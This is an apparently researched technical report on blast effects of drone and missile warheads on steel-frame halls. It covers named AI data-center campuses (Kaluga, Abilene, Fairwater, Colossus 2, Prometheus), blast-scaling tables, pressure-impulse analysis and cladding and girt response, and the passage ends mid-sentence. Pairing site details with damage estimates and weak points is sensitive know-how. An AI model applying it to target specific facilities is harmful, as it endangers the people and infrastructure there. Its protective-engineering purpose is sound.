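# Effects of drone, cruise and ballistic missile warheads on large steel-frame industrial buildings

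## The buildings and the weapons

Steel-frame halls are large buildings, usually of one storey, in which steel columns and beams carry a light roof and thin wall panels. Many modern warehouses and factories are built this way because it encloses a large floor area cheaply. So are many data centers, including some of the very large ones that technology companies have built in the 2020s to train and run artificial intelligence. Drones and missiles have hit all three types of building in recent wars. The damage comes from the explosion's air pressure, the impact of the weapon itself, flying metal, and afterwards fire, smoke and the water used to put the fire out. How much each one matters depends on the building's construction and the weapon.

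### A steel-frame hall from the ground up

The frame stands on concrete footings, one under each column. SteelConstruction.info's *Engineering students' guide to single storey buildings*, which covers British practice, notes that a footing heavy enough to stop the wind lifting the building is usually big enough to carry the building's weight. Bolts hold the foot of each column down and stop it sliding, but the joint does little to stop the column rotating. Engineers call this a "nominally pinned" base and choose it because a base that resisted rotation would need a more expensive steel connection and a much larger footing.

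Columns rise from the footings to the main roof beams. The usual arrangement in Britain is the portal frame, which has two columns and two sloping beams called rafters, with stiff joints at the eaves and the ridge. A long building is a row of these frames. Each frame is stiff across the building but flexible along it, so builders add diagonal bracing in some bays of the walls and roof to stop the row from folding over lengthwise. Wider halls often use trusses, which are lattices of lighter steel members, or flat beams on several lines of internal columns.

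Purlins (on the roof) and girts (on the walls; British engineers say "side rails") run between the main frames. Manufacturers bend them from thin galvanized sheet. They carry the outer panels, and the panels hold them straight. A slender purlin under load tends to twist and buckle sideways, and the sheet fastened along its top prevents this. STRUCTURE magazine's *Understanding Roof Systems of Metal Buildings* explains that purlins and panels act together as one system. A purlin that has lost its panels is therefore weaker than the design drawings assume.

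Two kinds of roof are common. On a sloping roof, profiled metal sheets or insulated panels sit directly on the purlins. A nearly flat roof has a ribbed steel deck covered with rigid insulation and then a waterproof membrane. Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe* puts the deck's thickness at 0.75 to 1.0 millimetres. The ribs provide most of the deck's stiffness. In the United States they are commonly 1.5 inches (38 millimetres) deep (Fisher 2004). ArcelorMittal's guidance on building envelopes describes deeper decks that can span from one main beam to the next without purlins.

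The wall cladding is about as thin. A single-skin sheet is typically 0.7 millimetres of coated steel, folded into a profile about 35 millimetres deep. Insulated panels have a core of foam or mineral wool between two such skins. These panels weigh 10 to 15 kilograms per square metre, according to SteelConstruction.info, and the purlins add about 3 kilograms. A square metre of complete roof can therefore weigh 13 to 18 kilograms, compared with about 360 kilograms for a concrete slab 150 millimetres thick.

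Engineers size all of this for the building's own weight, snow and wind. Wind can push or pull on both walls and roofs, so purlins and joints have to resist loads in both directions. The design loads are small. *Design Parameters for Data Center Facilities* (Linwood, 2023) mentions that the American loading standard sets a minimum roof load of 20 pounds per square foot, just under 1 kilopascal. Ordinary codes do not require resistance to explosions, and in Britain single-storey buildings do not normally need a fire-resisting frame either.

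Some large steel-frame industrial buildings have strength to spare. Fisher notes that designing a roof to carry 20 pounds per square foot of hanging pipes and equipment, where 10 would be enough, adds cost over a very large area, and advises the engineer to leave that choice to the owner. Spare capacity is smallest in pre-engineered metal buildings, which a manufacturer designs and ships as kits. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 1997) reported that manufacturers preferred the term "metal building systems" because computers now tailor each building. This tailoring reduces spare capacity, because each member is sized closely to its calculated load and has less strength left for any other load.

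### How a data hall differs from a warehouse

From outside, a data hall can look like a distribution warehouse, and the two come in similar sizes. In *Data Center*, the structural engineer Daryl Barone writes that data halls are typically a little over 200 feet (60 metres) wide. A one-storey hall is about 1,000 feet (300 metres) long, while a hall with two or three storeys is around 650 feet (200 metres) long and its roof may be 90 feet (27 metres) above the ground.

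Floors in commercial and storage buildings can usually carry 100 to 150 pounds per square foot, but server racks need about 400. Providing this capacity costs little extra on a ground-level slab. On an upper storey it requires heavy floor framing, which gives the building a much stronger skeleton than a shed has. Owners who cannot tolerate downtime may also choose to follow the design rules for hospitals and fire stations, which raises the design loads for wind and earthquake by roughly half. The law does not require this, according to Barone. Very long halls also have expansion joints, gaps of 2 to 8 inches with a separate row of columns on each side, so what looks like one building may be two or three structures side by side.

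Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and the equipment that removes it takes up a lot of room. Chillers (large refrigeration machines) stand on the roof or in a yard next to the hall, and a single unit can weigh tens of thousands of pounds. A roof that carries them needs far more steel than a warehouse roof. Barone adds that cooling can require openings in a quarter of the wall area. Some operators, such as the Russian internet company Yandex, use direct free cooling, in which fans draw outside air through the server rooms. Most AI servers now produce too much heat for air cooling. In *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft puts the load of a single rack at about 140 kilowatts, which requires piping liquid to the chips.

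Backup generators, their fuel tanks, transformers and switchgear usually stand outside too, often behind tall acoustic screens. Pipes and cables connect all this equipment to the racks, running overhead, under raised floors and through trenches. Servers stop within minutes if they lose coolant or power, even if the racks are undamaged. A warehouse has no comparable systems, so it can lose a corner of its roof and still store goods under the rest.

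The contents also cost far more than the shell. For one building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists an estimated $292 million for construction and a further $384 million for fitting out the interior. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an estimate by a research organisation that tracks AI data centers from satellite images and permits, puts the full capital cost at $3.9 billion per building including the computers, or roughly $87,000 per square metre of floor. On these estimates, the shell accounts for about 7 or 8 per cent of the total. For comparison, xAI paid $80 million for a warehouse of 93,000 square metres in Memphis and the 100 acres around it, according to Baxtel's *xAI*, a page in a data center directory. That is under $900 per square metre, including the land.

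### Published sizes of real sites

Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres), according to a figure cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The sites that matter for AI are many times larger, and their designs vary.

Yandex's Kaluga campus, south of Moscow, is the most conventional of them. It is also the one that has been attacked in a war, by Ukrainian drones in October 2026. Data Center Dynamics' *Yandex planning new 63MW data center in Kaluga, Russia* described plans for four data halls joined to a central building, with space for more than 3,800 racks of 15 kilowatts each. It is unclear whether the published area of 130,000 square metres is floor space, because Data Center Dynamics applies it to the data center, while Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data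 center in Russia* gives the same area, in square feet, for the campus.

Construction at Abilene began in June 2024. The site has eight near-identical buildings, and Epoch AI cites a blueprint that gives 484,960 square feet for one of them. Each building supports 103 megawatts of IT power, which excludes cooling and other overheads. One Abilene building therefore supports more IT power than the whole Kaluga campus, on about a third of the area. Crusoe (2025), the developer, rounds the area of the eight buildings to 4 million square feet and the total power to 1.2 gigawatts. The buildings cover a tenth of the site, and the rest holds power plant, cooling, roads and open ground.

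Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has racks on two storeys instead, which shortens the cables between them. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes three buildings with 1.2 million square feet under roof. A Baxtel entry lists the two main buildings as 61.5 and 26.5 feet tall (about 19 and 8 metres). Microsoft (2026) announced in June that the facility was fully operational, and CRN's *Microsoft Unveils 'World's Most Powerful AI Datacenter,' President Brad Smith Says* reports a capacity of 337.6 megawatts.

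Microsoft also reported that Fairwater used 26.5 million pounds of structural steel, which is about 108 kilograms per square metre under roof. A plain portal-frame warehouse commonly needs less than half as much per square metre. Test results from light metal sheds should therefore apply rather poorly to Fairwater's frame, though they should apply quite well to its outer skin if that is ordinary cladding.

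Colossus 2 in Memphis, which began as a warehouse, is the opposite case. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI bought the million-square-foot building in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts running there six months later. The site has since grown to several buildings, and Epoch AI now ranks it as the world's largest AI data center by IT power.

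Some halls are lighter still. At its Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, Meta houses part of the computing in what it calls rapid deployment structures. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* describes them as aluminium frames with a weatherproof fabric cover, and Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* gives their size as about 125,000 square feet each, based on city permits. Some data centers are heavier, with precast concrete beams, columns or wall panels. The engineering firm gbc engineers (2025) recommends precast beams for large spans and heavy loads. A concrete wall panel weighs tens of times as much as steel cladding and responds quite differently to a pressure wave.

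| Site | Form | Area | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex, Kaluga | Four halls and a central building | 130,000 m² | 63 MW | Data Center Dynamics |
| Stargate, Abilene | Eight large halls | About 45,000 m² each | 103 MW of IT power each, 824 MW in all | Epoch AI |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Three buildings, racks on two storeys | About 111,000 m² under roof | 338 MW | Microsoft; CRN |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Converted warehouse, later additions | About 93,000 m² for the warehouse | 1,246 MW of IT power for the whole site | Bisnow; Epoch AI |
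| Prometheus, Ohio | Fabric-covered halls beside conventional ones | About 11,600 m² per fabric hall | 676 MW of IT power for the whole site | Cleanview; Epoch AI |

The power figures for Kaluga (63 megawatts) and Fairwater (338 megawatts) are capacities that the companies or the press announced, while Epoch AI's figures are estimates of IT power alone.

### Three classes of weapon

One-way attack drones are small uncrewed aircraft that carry a warhead and destroy themselves when they hit. The best-known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iran's Shahed Drones* (2026) attributes its importance to its long range, low price and ease of mass production. The drone flies a pre-programmed course to a fixed point. Open Source Munitions Portal's *Shahed-136 series* lists it at 3.5 metres long and 2.5 metres across the wings, with warheads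 of up to 50 kilograms. Some Russian versions carry heavier warheads. Defensemirror.com's *Russia Makes Iranian Shahed-136 Drones More Lethal with Heavier Warhead* (2025) relays a Ukrainian military intelligence report of one weighing 90 kilograms. Ukraine's FP-1 has published payloads of about 60 to 120 kilograms. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) includes a statement from the FP-1's maker that this type struck Kaluga.

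Cruise missiles are also pilotless aircraft, but larger and faster. Most have a small jet engine and fly low at a little under the speed of sound. A ballistic missile has a rocket motor that burns for a minute or so and throws it high into the air. The missile, or just its front end, then falls towards the target at several times the speed of sound.

| Class | Example | Published warhead mass | Typical speed |
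|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone | Shahed-136 / Geran-2 | 50 kg; 90 kg in a later version | About 50 m/s |
| One-way attack drone | FP-1 | 60–120 kg | Similar |
| Cruise missile | Tomahawk (US) | 450 kg class | About 240 m/s |
| Cruise missile | Storm Shadow / SCALP (UK and France) | About 450 kg | About 270 m/s |
| Cruise missile | Kalibr (Russia) | About 450 kg | About 240 m/s |
| Ballistic missile | ATACMS, single-warhead version (US) | About 225 kg | Supersonic |
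| Ballistic missile | Fateh-110 (Iran) | About 450–500 kg | Supersonic |
| Ballistic missile | Iskander-M (Russia) | About 480 kg | Supersonic |

Reference works differ by tens of kilograms on several of these warhead weights, and a single missile type may carry different warheads. Some weapons exceed this weight range, including several of Iran's longer-range ballistic missiles, which carry more than 500 kilograms.

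A warhead's mass includes its metal case, which can weigh more than the explosive inside. Treating the whole mass as explosive is probably the most common mistake in press accounts of strikes. For example, the American Mk 82, which is a bomb and not a drone or missile warhead, has a nominal weight of 500 pounds (227 kilograms) but holds just under 90 kilograms of explosive. Using the full 227 kilograms in a blast formula would overstate the charge by a factor of two and a half. The ratio of explosive to total mass varies between warheads, and for many missiles nobody has published it.

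A weapon's impact adds to the damage from its warhead, and the impact energy rises with the square of the weapon's speed. A drone flying at 50 metres per second carries a little over 1 kilojoule per kilogram, which is trivial compared with an explosion. A cruise missile at 240 metres per second carries about 29 kilojoules per kilogram. A ballistic missile at 1,000 metres per second, a plausible order of magnitude, carries 500 kilojoules per kilogram, roughly an eighth of the energy in a kilogram of TNT. A heavy ballistic missile would wreck part of a light building even if its warhead failed to explode.

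Drones with piston engines burn petrol and cruise missiles burn jet fuel. Either may arrive with fuel left in the tank, particularly if the target is well inside its maximum range. This fuel adds little to the blast but can start or feed a fire. Ballistic missiles have generally burnt their propellant long before they land.

A weapon that has been shot down can still damage a building. When an interceptor breaks up an incoming weapon, the engine, airframe, fuel and parts of the interceptor fall to the ground, occasionally along with a live warhead. A thin steel roof offers little protection against any of them. A building can therefore burn even when the defenders shot down everything they aimed at, and a report of "falling debris" does not rule out an explosion or a serious fire.

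### What an explosion does, in plain terms

When a warhead detonates, the explosive turns into hot, high-pressure gas in well under a thousandth of a second. The gas pushes the surrounding air outwards, creating a blast wave. At any point in the wave's path, the pressure jumps almost instantly, falls over several thousandths of a second, and dips slightly below normal before returning to it. Because of this dip, panels sometimes fall outwards, towards the explosion.

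Overpressure is the amount by which a blast raises the air pressure above its normal value of about 101 kilopascals. One kilopascal equals one kilonewton per square metre, so blast pressures can be compared directly with building loads. The 20 pounds per square foot in the American roof rule is about 1 kilopascal, so an overpressure of 10 kilopascals is about ten times that load.

The damage a blast does depends on both its peak pressure and its impulse, which is the pressure added up over the time it acts and measures the total push on a surface. A blast that starts at 10 kilopascals and fades evenly to nothing in 20 milliseconds has an impulse of half of 10 times 20, or 100 kilopascal-milliseconds. A violent gust of wind that holds 1 kilopascal for three seconds delivers 3,000, thirty times as much. Because the blast is so brief, 10 kilopascals is not necessarily ten times as destructive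 as the design load. A thin sheet of cladding responds so fast that the peak pressure may tear it loose, while a heavy column has hardly begun to move before the pressure has gone.

Explosives are compared by their TNT equivalent, the mass of TNT that would produce the same blast. Many military explosives are somewhat more powerful than TNT per kilogram, so a warhead's TNT equivalent is often a little larger than the mass of its explosive. It is still usually well below the mass of the whole warhead.

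The explosion shatters the warhead's case and throws out fragments faster than a rifle bullet. They slow down with distance, but they can go through sheet steel, pipes, tanks and electronic equipment far beyond the point where the blast wave has become harmless. Torn panels, bolts and broken glass from the building add to the fragments.

A strike can cause both structural and functional loss. Structural loss is damage to the building, such as buckled columns, a hole in the roof, or walls stripped of panels. Functional loss is computing capacity that stops working, whatever the condition of the building. In most warehouses, more structural loss means more functional loss, but a data hall can lose computing capacity with little structural damage. Linwood's engineering explanation is that concrete dust in a cooling system can shut equipment down even when the structure has lost none of its strength.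 For such buildings, the consequences of an outage usually outweigh the cost of the physical damage. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, the company reported structural damage, disrupted power, and further damage from water released by its fire-suppression systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

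## Blast pressure from a detonation outside the building

A warhead that explodes beside a hall, or over the next building, damages the hall mainly through fragments and air pressure. Engineers can estimate the pressure over open ground fairly well from the size of the charge and its distance. The effect on a wall also depends on how long the pressure lasts and which way the wall faces.

### From the charge to the far side of the hall

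Karlos and Solomos (2013), in *Calculation of Blast Loads for Application to Structural Components*, a European Commission manual, put the share of an explosive's chemical energy that detonation releases at about a third. The rest comes out more slowly as the hot products mix with air and burn. The front of the blast wave travels faster than sound and weakens as it spreads. Behind the front the pressure dies away along a curve that engineers usually write as

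P(t) = Pso × (1 − t/to) × e^(−b·t/to)

Here Pso is the peak overpressure, t is the time since the front arrived, to is the duration of the push (the "positive phase"), and b sets how quickly the pressure decays. The area under the curve is the impulse. The peak falls and the push lasts longer as distance from the detonation increases.

Pso is also called the incident overpressure. It acts on a surface that lies along the wave's path, such as a flat roof. A wall that faces the explosion gets more, because the moving air runs into it and stops. For a wave that strikes head-on, Karlos and Solomos give the reflected overpressure as

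Pr = 2 × Pso × (7Po + 4Pso) / (7Po + Pso)

where Po is normal air pressure, about 101 kPa. A weak blast roughly doubles: 10 kPa becomes 21. A blast of 100 kPa becomes about 274. The formula tops out at eight times the incident value, although very strong blasts exceed that because air at such pressures no longer behaves as the formula assumes.

The extra pressure on the front wall does not last. Air escapes over the roof and around the ends, and the load drops to the incident pressure plus the push of the wind behind the front. That wind is weak at the pressures that matter here, about 3 kPa behind a 29 kPa front. Karlos and Solomos estimate the time the drop takes as

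tC = 4S / [(1 + S/G) × Cr]

where S is the smaller of the wall's height and half its width, G is the larger of the two, and Cr is the speed of sound in the compressed air. Their worked example, a building 3.1 metres high and 6 metres wide, clears in 13.5 milliseconds. A hall wall 10 metres high and 300 metres long would need around 100. The push from a few hundred kilograms of explosive is over well before that, so most of a long wall takes nearly the full reflected load.

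The wave then crosses the roof and side walls and curls down behind the building. STRUCTURE magazine's *Determination of Blast Loads on Buildings* describes the roof load as high and brief at the near edge, and lower and longer-lasting towards the far end. In the Karlos and Solomos example, 1,000 kilograms of plastic explosive detonates 27 metres away. The incident overpressure at the front is 160 kPa, but the average peak over the roof is 77 kPa, and the rear wall receives 80 kPa.

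A data hall is too large for the blast wave to load all of it at once. At 50 metres from a detonation of 500 kilograms of TNT, the region of raised pressure is only about 10 metres deep, and it crosses the roof at slightly more than the speed of sound. If the incident overpressure is 29 kPa at the near wall of a 60-metre-wide hall, it is roughly 10 kPa at the far edge, which the wave reaches about a sixth of a second later.

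A weaker but much longer suction follows the push. On the roof in the worked example, the suction peaks at 42 kPa and lasts 180 milliseconds, while the push peaks at 77 kPa and lasts 32 milliseconds, so the suction has about three times the impulse. Designers usually leave the suction out, reasoning that the push does the main structural damage. That is sensible for a concrete slab but harder to defend for a light steel roof that relies on its fasteners to stay down.

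### Cube-root scaling

Blast engineers compare explosions of different sizes using the scaled distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

R is the distance from the charge in metres, W is the charge's TNT equivalent in kilograms, and Z is in metres per cube root of a kilogram. Two charges of the same explosive and shape, in the same air, produce the same overpressure at the same Z. The cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume of air, which grows with the cube of distance.

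Ten times the charge therefore produces a given overpressure at only 2.15 times the distance (the cube root of ten). For example, 50 kilograms of TNT on the ground gives 26 kPa at 25 metres, and 500 kilograms gives the same overpressure at 54 metres. The duration of the blast pressure increases by the same factor as the distance, so the load from the larger charge at 54 metres lasts 2.15 times as long and delivers 2.15 times the impulse.

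Cube-root scaling also reduces the effect of errors in the charge mass. Overstating the mass by a factor of two and a half, as in the Mk 82 example, increases the calculated distance for a given pressure by only about 36 per cent. Such errors have a larger effect on the pressure calculated at a fixed distance. Doubling a charge from 200 to 400 kilograms raises the overpressure at 50 metres by about 40 per cent.

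### The Kingery-Bulmash curves

Scaling uses measurements of one explosion to predict the blast from another. The standard measurements come from four TNT explosions of 5 to 500 tons that the United States, Canada and Britain recorded in Canada between 1959 and 1964. Charles Kingery fitted curves to the results in 1966. In 1984 he and Gerald Bulmash reissued the curves, adding reflected pressure and impulse but no new data from ground explosions. Swisdak recounts this history in *Simplified Kingery Airblast Calculations* (1994) and replaces the long original equations with shorter ones that agree with them to within 1 per cent on average.

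The smallest of the four charges was about ten times larger than the largest considered here, so applying the curves to a drone warhead means scaling them down a long way. There is good reason to trust this scaling at moderate distances. *Blast Effects Computer* (Hamilton, Crull and Swisdak, 2018), the manual for a US Department of Defense calculator that uses Swisdak's equations, reports that the calculator's results fall within a few per cent of measurements.

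The table below applies those equations to bare TNT on open, level ground at sea level. The reflected values use the head-on formula above, and the impulse values are incident.

| TNT equivalent | Distance | Scaled distance (m/kg^(1/3)) | Incident overpressure (kPa) | Reflected overpressure (kPa) | Incident impulse (kPa-ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg | 25 m | 6.8 | 26 | 58 | 165 |
| 50 kg | 50 m | 13.6 | 9.9 | 21 | 85 |
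| 50 kg | 100 m | 27.1 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 43 |
| 50 kg | 200 m | 54.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 21 |
| 200 kg | 25 m | 4.3 | 57 | 140 | 400 |
| 200 kg | 50 m | 8.5 | 19 | 40 | 210 |
| 200 kg | 100 m | 17.1 | 7.4 | 15 | 110 |
| 200 kg | 200 m | 34.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 54 |
| 500 kg | 25 m | 3.1 | 104 | 290 | 710 |
| 500 kg | 50 m | 6.3 | 29 | 66 | 380 |
| 500 kg | 100 m | 12.6 | 11 | 23 | 200 |
| 500 kg | 200 m | 25.2 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 100 |

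Warheads hold less explosive than their total mass, so the 500-kilogram rows are a cautious upper case for most of the weapons listed earlier.

Pressure falls with distance much faster than impulse does. Doubling the distance from a 500-kilogram charge from 25 to 50 metres cuts the incident overpressure by nearly three quarters but the impulse by less than half.

### Why a short push does less

A panel or beam that is pushed and released swings at its own rate, and the time for one full swing is its natural period. Long, flexible members have longer periods than small, stiff ones. Karlos and Solomos treat a blast as "impulsive" when it lasts less than about a quarter of the natural period. The pressure has then gone before the member has moved far, so the damage depends on the impulse. When the blast lasts longer than the natural period, the damage depends on the peak pressure.

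In December 2005, a cloud of petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England and damaged the concrete wall panels of a nearby office building, Northgate House. Two batches of panels differed slightly in their reinforcing steel, and one had minor damage while the other cracked severely. *The importance of considering realistic blast waveforms* (Stirling, Misselbrook and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study that used this contrast to estimate the load on the panels. The study estimated a peak pressure of about 17 kPa, a duration of about 1.4 seconds and an impulse of 11,000 kPa-ms. Investigators have not settled the exact form of the blast.

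According to the table, 200 kilograms of TNT at 50 metres gives a slightly higher peak pressure, 19 kPa, but only about a fiftieth of the impulse, 210 kPa-ms. Nuclear blasts, like the Buncefield explosion, last much longer. A 20-kiloton weapon has 100,000 times the yield of 200 kilograms of TNT, so by cube-root scaling its push at the same overpressure lasts about 46 times as long, or around a second instead of 23 milliseconds.

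Many published damage tables are less reliable because they leave out how long the blast pressure lasts. *Explosive Blast*, a chapter of an American guide to protecting schools, lists the overpressures at which different kinds of building suffer damage, without their durations. One of its three sources is *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, and a nuclear blast lasts much longer than the blast from a warhead of a few hundred kilograms. Using such a list for the smaller warhead will tend to overstate the damage to large, flexible parts of a building. It should be less misleading for a small sheet of cladding between two girts, which may swing so fast that even a 20-millisecond push is long by comparison.

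### How to read a pressure-impulse diagram

A pressure-impulse diagram plots both quantities, usually with impulse on the horizontal axis and pressure on the vertical. Each curve is roughly L-shaped and marks one level of damage to one kind of panel or building. An engineer calculates the pressure and impulse of a blast and plots them as a point. If the point falls above and to the right of a curve, the blast does at least that much damage.

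The vertical part of the L is the smallest impulse that can cause the damage, however high the pressure. The horizontal part is the smallest pressure that can cause it, however long the pressure lasts. Near the corner, the damage depends on both pressure and impulse, and on the shape of the pulse.

Suppose a hypothetical wall panel has a natural period of 200 milliseconds and breaks under a steady load of 10 kPa. In the simplest elastic theory, a load that arrives suddenly and stays bends the panel twice as far as the same load applied gently, so 5 kPa is enough to break it. This pressure sets the horizontal part of the curve. A very short load breaks the panel if its impulse reaches the panel's strength times its period divided by 2π, or about 320 kPa-ms, which sets the vertical part.

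A 200 kg TNT charge detonated 50 metres away exposes a panel side-on to the blast to a peak pressure of 19 kPa and an impulse of 210 kPa-ms. The pressure is nearly four times the 5 kPa limit, but the panel survives because the impulse is too small. If the panel faces the blast, reflection raises the load to 40 kPa and about 410 kPa-ms, and the panel breaks. The Buncefield load has a lower peak pressure than either of these, but it is many times greater than the load needed to break the panel. Real steel panels stretch and bend permanently before they tear, so they can absorb more than this theory allows, provided the fastenings hold.

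*The Application of Pressure-Impulse Curves in a Blast Exceedance Analysis* (Marx and Werts, 2013) applies the method to whole buildings. Marx and Werts plotted about 25,000 possible gas explosions per building at a hypothetical chemical plant against US Department of Defense curves for small brick buildings. On those curves, "100 per cent damage" means the building would cost too much to repair, though it may still be standing. Similar curves exist for metal buildings. Where no curve matches the building, Marx and Werts recommend using the curve for a weaker type of building.

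The curves also depend on the pulse used to draw them, and most assume a push without suction. Stirling and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out suction for one simulated gas explosion. With the push alone, a simple model of a Northgate panel predicted a permanent bend of about 200 millimetres inwards. With suction included, it predicted about 120 millimetres outwards, in agreement with a detailed computer model. Suction from a high explosive is weaker relative to the push than in that simulation, so the error from ignoring it may be smaller for a warhead.

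### Where the estimates go wrong

The Kingery-Bulmash curves are least reliable very close to the charge. The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of blast parameters in the near-field for spherical free-air explosions* finds them accurate at medium and large scaled distances, but notes that researchers seriously doubt their accuracy at small ones, where few measurements exist. The curves also assume that nothing stands between the charge and the building. *Explosions in complex geometries* states that simple formulas of this kind leave out reflections, sheltering and channelling, so they do not work in complicated surroundings or for explosions inside a building.

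Blast pressure is hard to predict on a campus of parallel halls. One hall can partly shelter another, but a blast in the gap between them can reflect back and forth, which raises the pressure on both walls and makes it last longer. Screens, generator enclosures and cooling units make prediction harder still. Only a computer simulation of the particular site can account for these effects, and its results still depend on exactly where the explosion happens.

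The warhead's steel case adds further uncertainty because it absorbs energy as it bursts and flies apart. One common formula cuts the effective charge to about half when the case weighs one and a half times as much as the explosive, which shortens the distance for a given overpressure by about a fifth. The lost blast energy goes into fragments, which can still do damage at that distance. Hamilton and colleagues removed all data on particular munitions from the public version of their calculator, so it covers only bare or lightly cased charges.

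TNT equivalence also varies with distance and with the quantity measured, as Swisdak and Sadwin show in *Airblast Equivalent Weight and Yield Determinations*. In their sample calculation, a 500-pound charge is equivalent to 1.44 times its weight in TNT based on the blast's arrival time, but only 1.07 times based on impulse. Because blast distances scale with the cube root of charge weight, the difference changes distances by only about 10 per cent.

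The height of the explosion affects the blast pressure because the ground reflects the blast. On a perfectly hard surface, a charge would behave like one twice its size in open air. Karlos and Solomos use a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 because some of the energy goes into forming a crater. When the explosion is above the ground, the direct and reflected waves can merge further out into a single stronger front called a Mach stem, so the table does not give an upper limit for every height. The warhead's orientation also affects the pressure, though less with distance, because warheads are usually longer than they are wide and produce an uneven blast at close range.

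At low pressures, wind and temperature bend the blast wave up or down, and Swisdak cautions that measurements may differ significantly from the curves. The table's value of 1.5 kPa for 50 kilograms at 200 metres is therefore a rough figure.

### Using distance to protect buildings

Protective engineers mostly use these calculations to set standoff distance, the gap between a possible explosion and what they want to protect. They choose a charge to design for, calculate the pressure and impulse at each wall, and then move the building, strengthen it or accept the damage. Karlos and Solomos suggest adding 20 per cent to the charge as a safety margin, which increases the required distance by only 6 per cent. Tools such as the Joint Research Centre's *BLADE v.3.0* can then estimate the damage to walls, side panels and steel members. Hamilton and colleagues recommend the full design manuals instead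 of the quick calculator for final designs of military protective structures.

A fence can keep a car bomb at a distance, but a drone can fly over it. The owner of a data campus has more control over the spacing between buildings, and between the halls and their generators, fuel and cooling plant. Enough space can prevent an explosion at one hall from stripping the cladding off the next. In the table, the first few tens of metres appear to reduce the pressure most. For 500 kilograms of explosive, the incident overpressure falls by 75 kPa between 25 and 50 metres, and by another 18 kPa between 50 and 100 metres. Whether the remaining 11 kPa at 100 metres is low enough depends on the cladding and frame.

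*Explosive Blast* notes that greater standoff reduces the need for strengthening but requires more land and a longer perimeter to secure. At an AI campus, it also requires longer pipes and power lines, and longer data cables between halls that have to work as one computer. Spacing the halls farther apart to limit blast damage therefore makes the computers run slower.

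## How cladding, roof and frame respond to blast

When a blast wave hits a steel-frame hall, the roof and wall panels take the pressure first. They push on the purlins and girts, which push on the main frames, and the frames carry the force into the ground. The panels and their screws are the weakest parts of the building and can pass on only as much force as they can withstand, so their strength partly determines how much force reaches the main frames.

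### From the panels to the frame

Blast pressure bends a panel inwards between its supports until its ribs buckle. As it bends further, the sheet stretches and pulls on the screws along its edges, and the metal may tear around the screw heads. A panel that withstands the pressure springs back, and the suction that follows pulls it outwards against the same screws.

*Blast-Resistant Capacities of Cold-Formed Steel Panels* (Stea, Sock and Caltagirone, 1981) describes seven US Army tests at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army fixed steel panels to wooden boxes and detonated about 900 kilograms of artillery propellant, moving the boxes closer each time. The lightest panel, a ribbed wall sheet about 0.6 millimetres thick that spanned 1.5 metres between supports, was undamaged at 9 kPa but permanently bent by 19 millimetres at 14 kPa. Heavier floor and roof decks had no damage at 21 kPa, and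 the strongest had none at 39 kPa. Every connection held, including those on a deck that received 103 kPa, although Stea and colleagues endorse ordinary screws only up to 34.5 kPa.

These panels sat on stout steel plates that hardly moved, but in a real building they sit on purlins and girts, which bend and twist. A typical girt has a Z-shaped cross-section, with the cladding screwed to its outer flange. Blast pressure from outside compresses the outer flange, which the cladding keeps straight. When the girt springs back, the compression moves to the inner flange. Nothing holds that flange, so it can buckle sideways and the girt can fail after the blast pressure has gone.

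A girt that runs continuously past the outside of the columns can resist about twice as much long-lasting pressure as one that stops at each column, according to *Building Siting Screening Criteria for Structural Failure Hazards to Occupants* (Waclawczyk and Whitney, 2019). The two walls might look much the same to an inspector.

The load on roof members reverses in a similar way. Blast pressure pushes a roof down, as snow does, but suction then lifts it. In a truss, this lift can compress lower members that everyday loads only stretch. Structure magazine's *Analyzing Cold Formed Steel Roof Trusses for Blast Loading* therefore covers two cases, the push alone and the push followed by suction.

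The main frames respond last because they are much heavier than the cladding. A frame that sways too far yields near the eaves or the column bases, and each yielded point then acts like a stiff hinge. With enough of these hinges, the frame can fold over. A column may also buckle under the weight of the roof once it loses the girts that braced it.

### The single-degree-of-freedom model

Engineers usually estimate damage by treating each panel, girt or frame as one weight on one spring. They call this a single-degree-of-freedom model because one number, such as the distance the middle of a girt has moved, describes the position of the whole member. The equation of motion is

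K × M × a + R(x) = F(t)

M is the mass of the member and the cladding it carries, x is the movement at mid-span, and a is the acceleration there. F(t) is the blast force at time t, which equals the pressure multiplied by the area the member supports. K corrects for the ends moving less than the middle. For an evenly loaded beam on simple supports, K is 0.78 while the beam is elastic and 0.66 once it has yielded.

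In the usual version, the member's resistance, R(x), rises in proportion to x until the steel yields at a movement xe, then stays constant at the member's full strength, Ru. A computer solves the equation in steps of a fraction of a millisecond until the movement reaches its peak, xm.

Engineers convert that peak into two measures of damage. The ductility ratio is xm divided by xe, so any value above 1 means a permanent bend. The support rotation is the angle through which the ends of the member turn:

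rotation = arctan(2 × xm / L)

where L is the span. A girt 6.1 metres long that moves 63.5 millimetres at mid-span has a support rotation of 1.2 degrees.

The Army's criteria set one deformation limit for buildings that must be reusable after an explosion and a looser one for buildings that only have to protect people once. These limits were 1 and 2 degrees of rotation for girts, and ductility ratios of 1.25 and 1.75 for panels. Stea and colleagues recommended raising the panel limits to 3 and 6 after tests in which the panels bent much further than expected without failing.

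A later standard, which US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineering and Construction Bulletin No. 2007-1* (2007) announced, grades each component on a scale of five levels. Harrison, in *West Fertilizer Explosion Structural Damage and Source Energy*, reproduces them:

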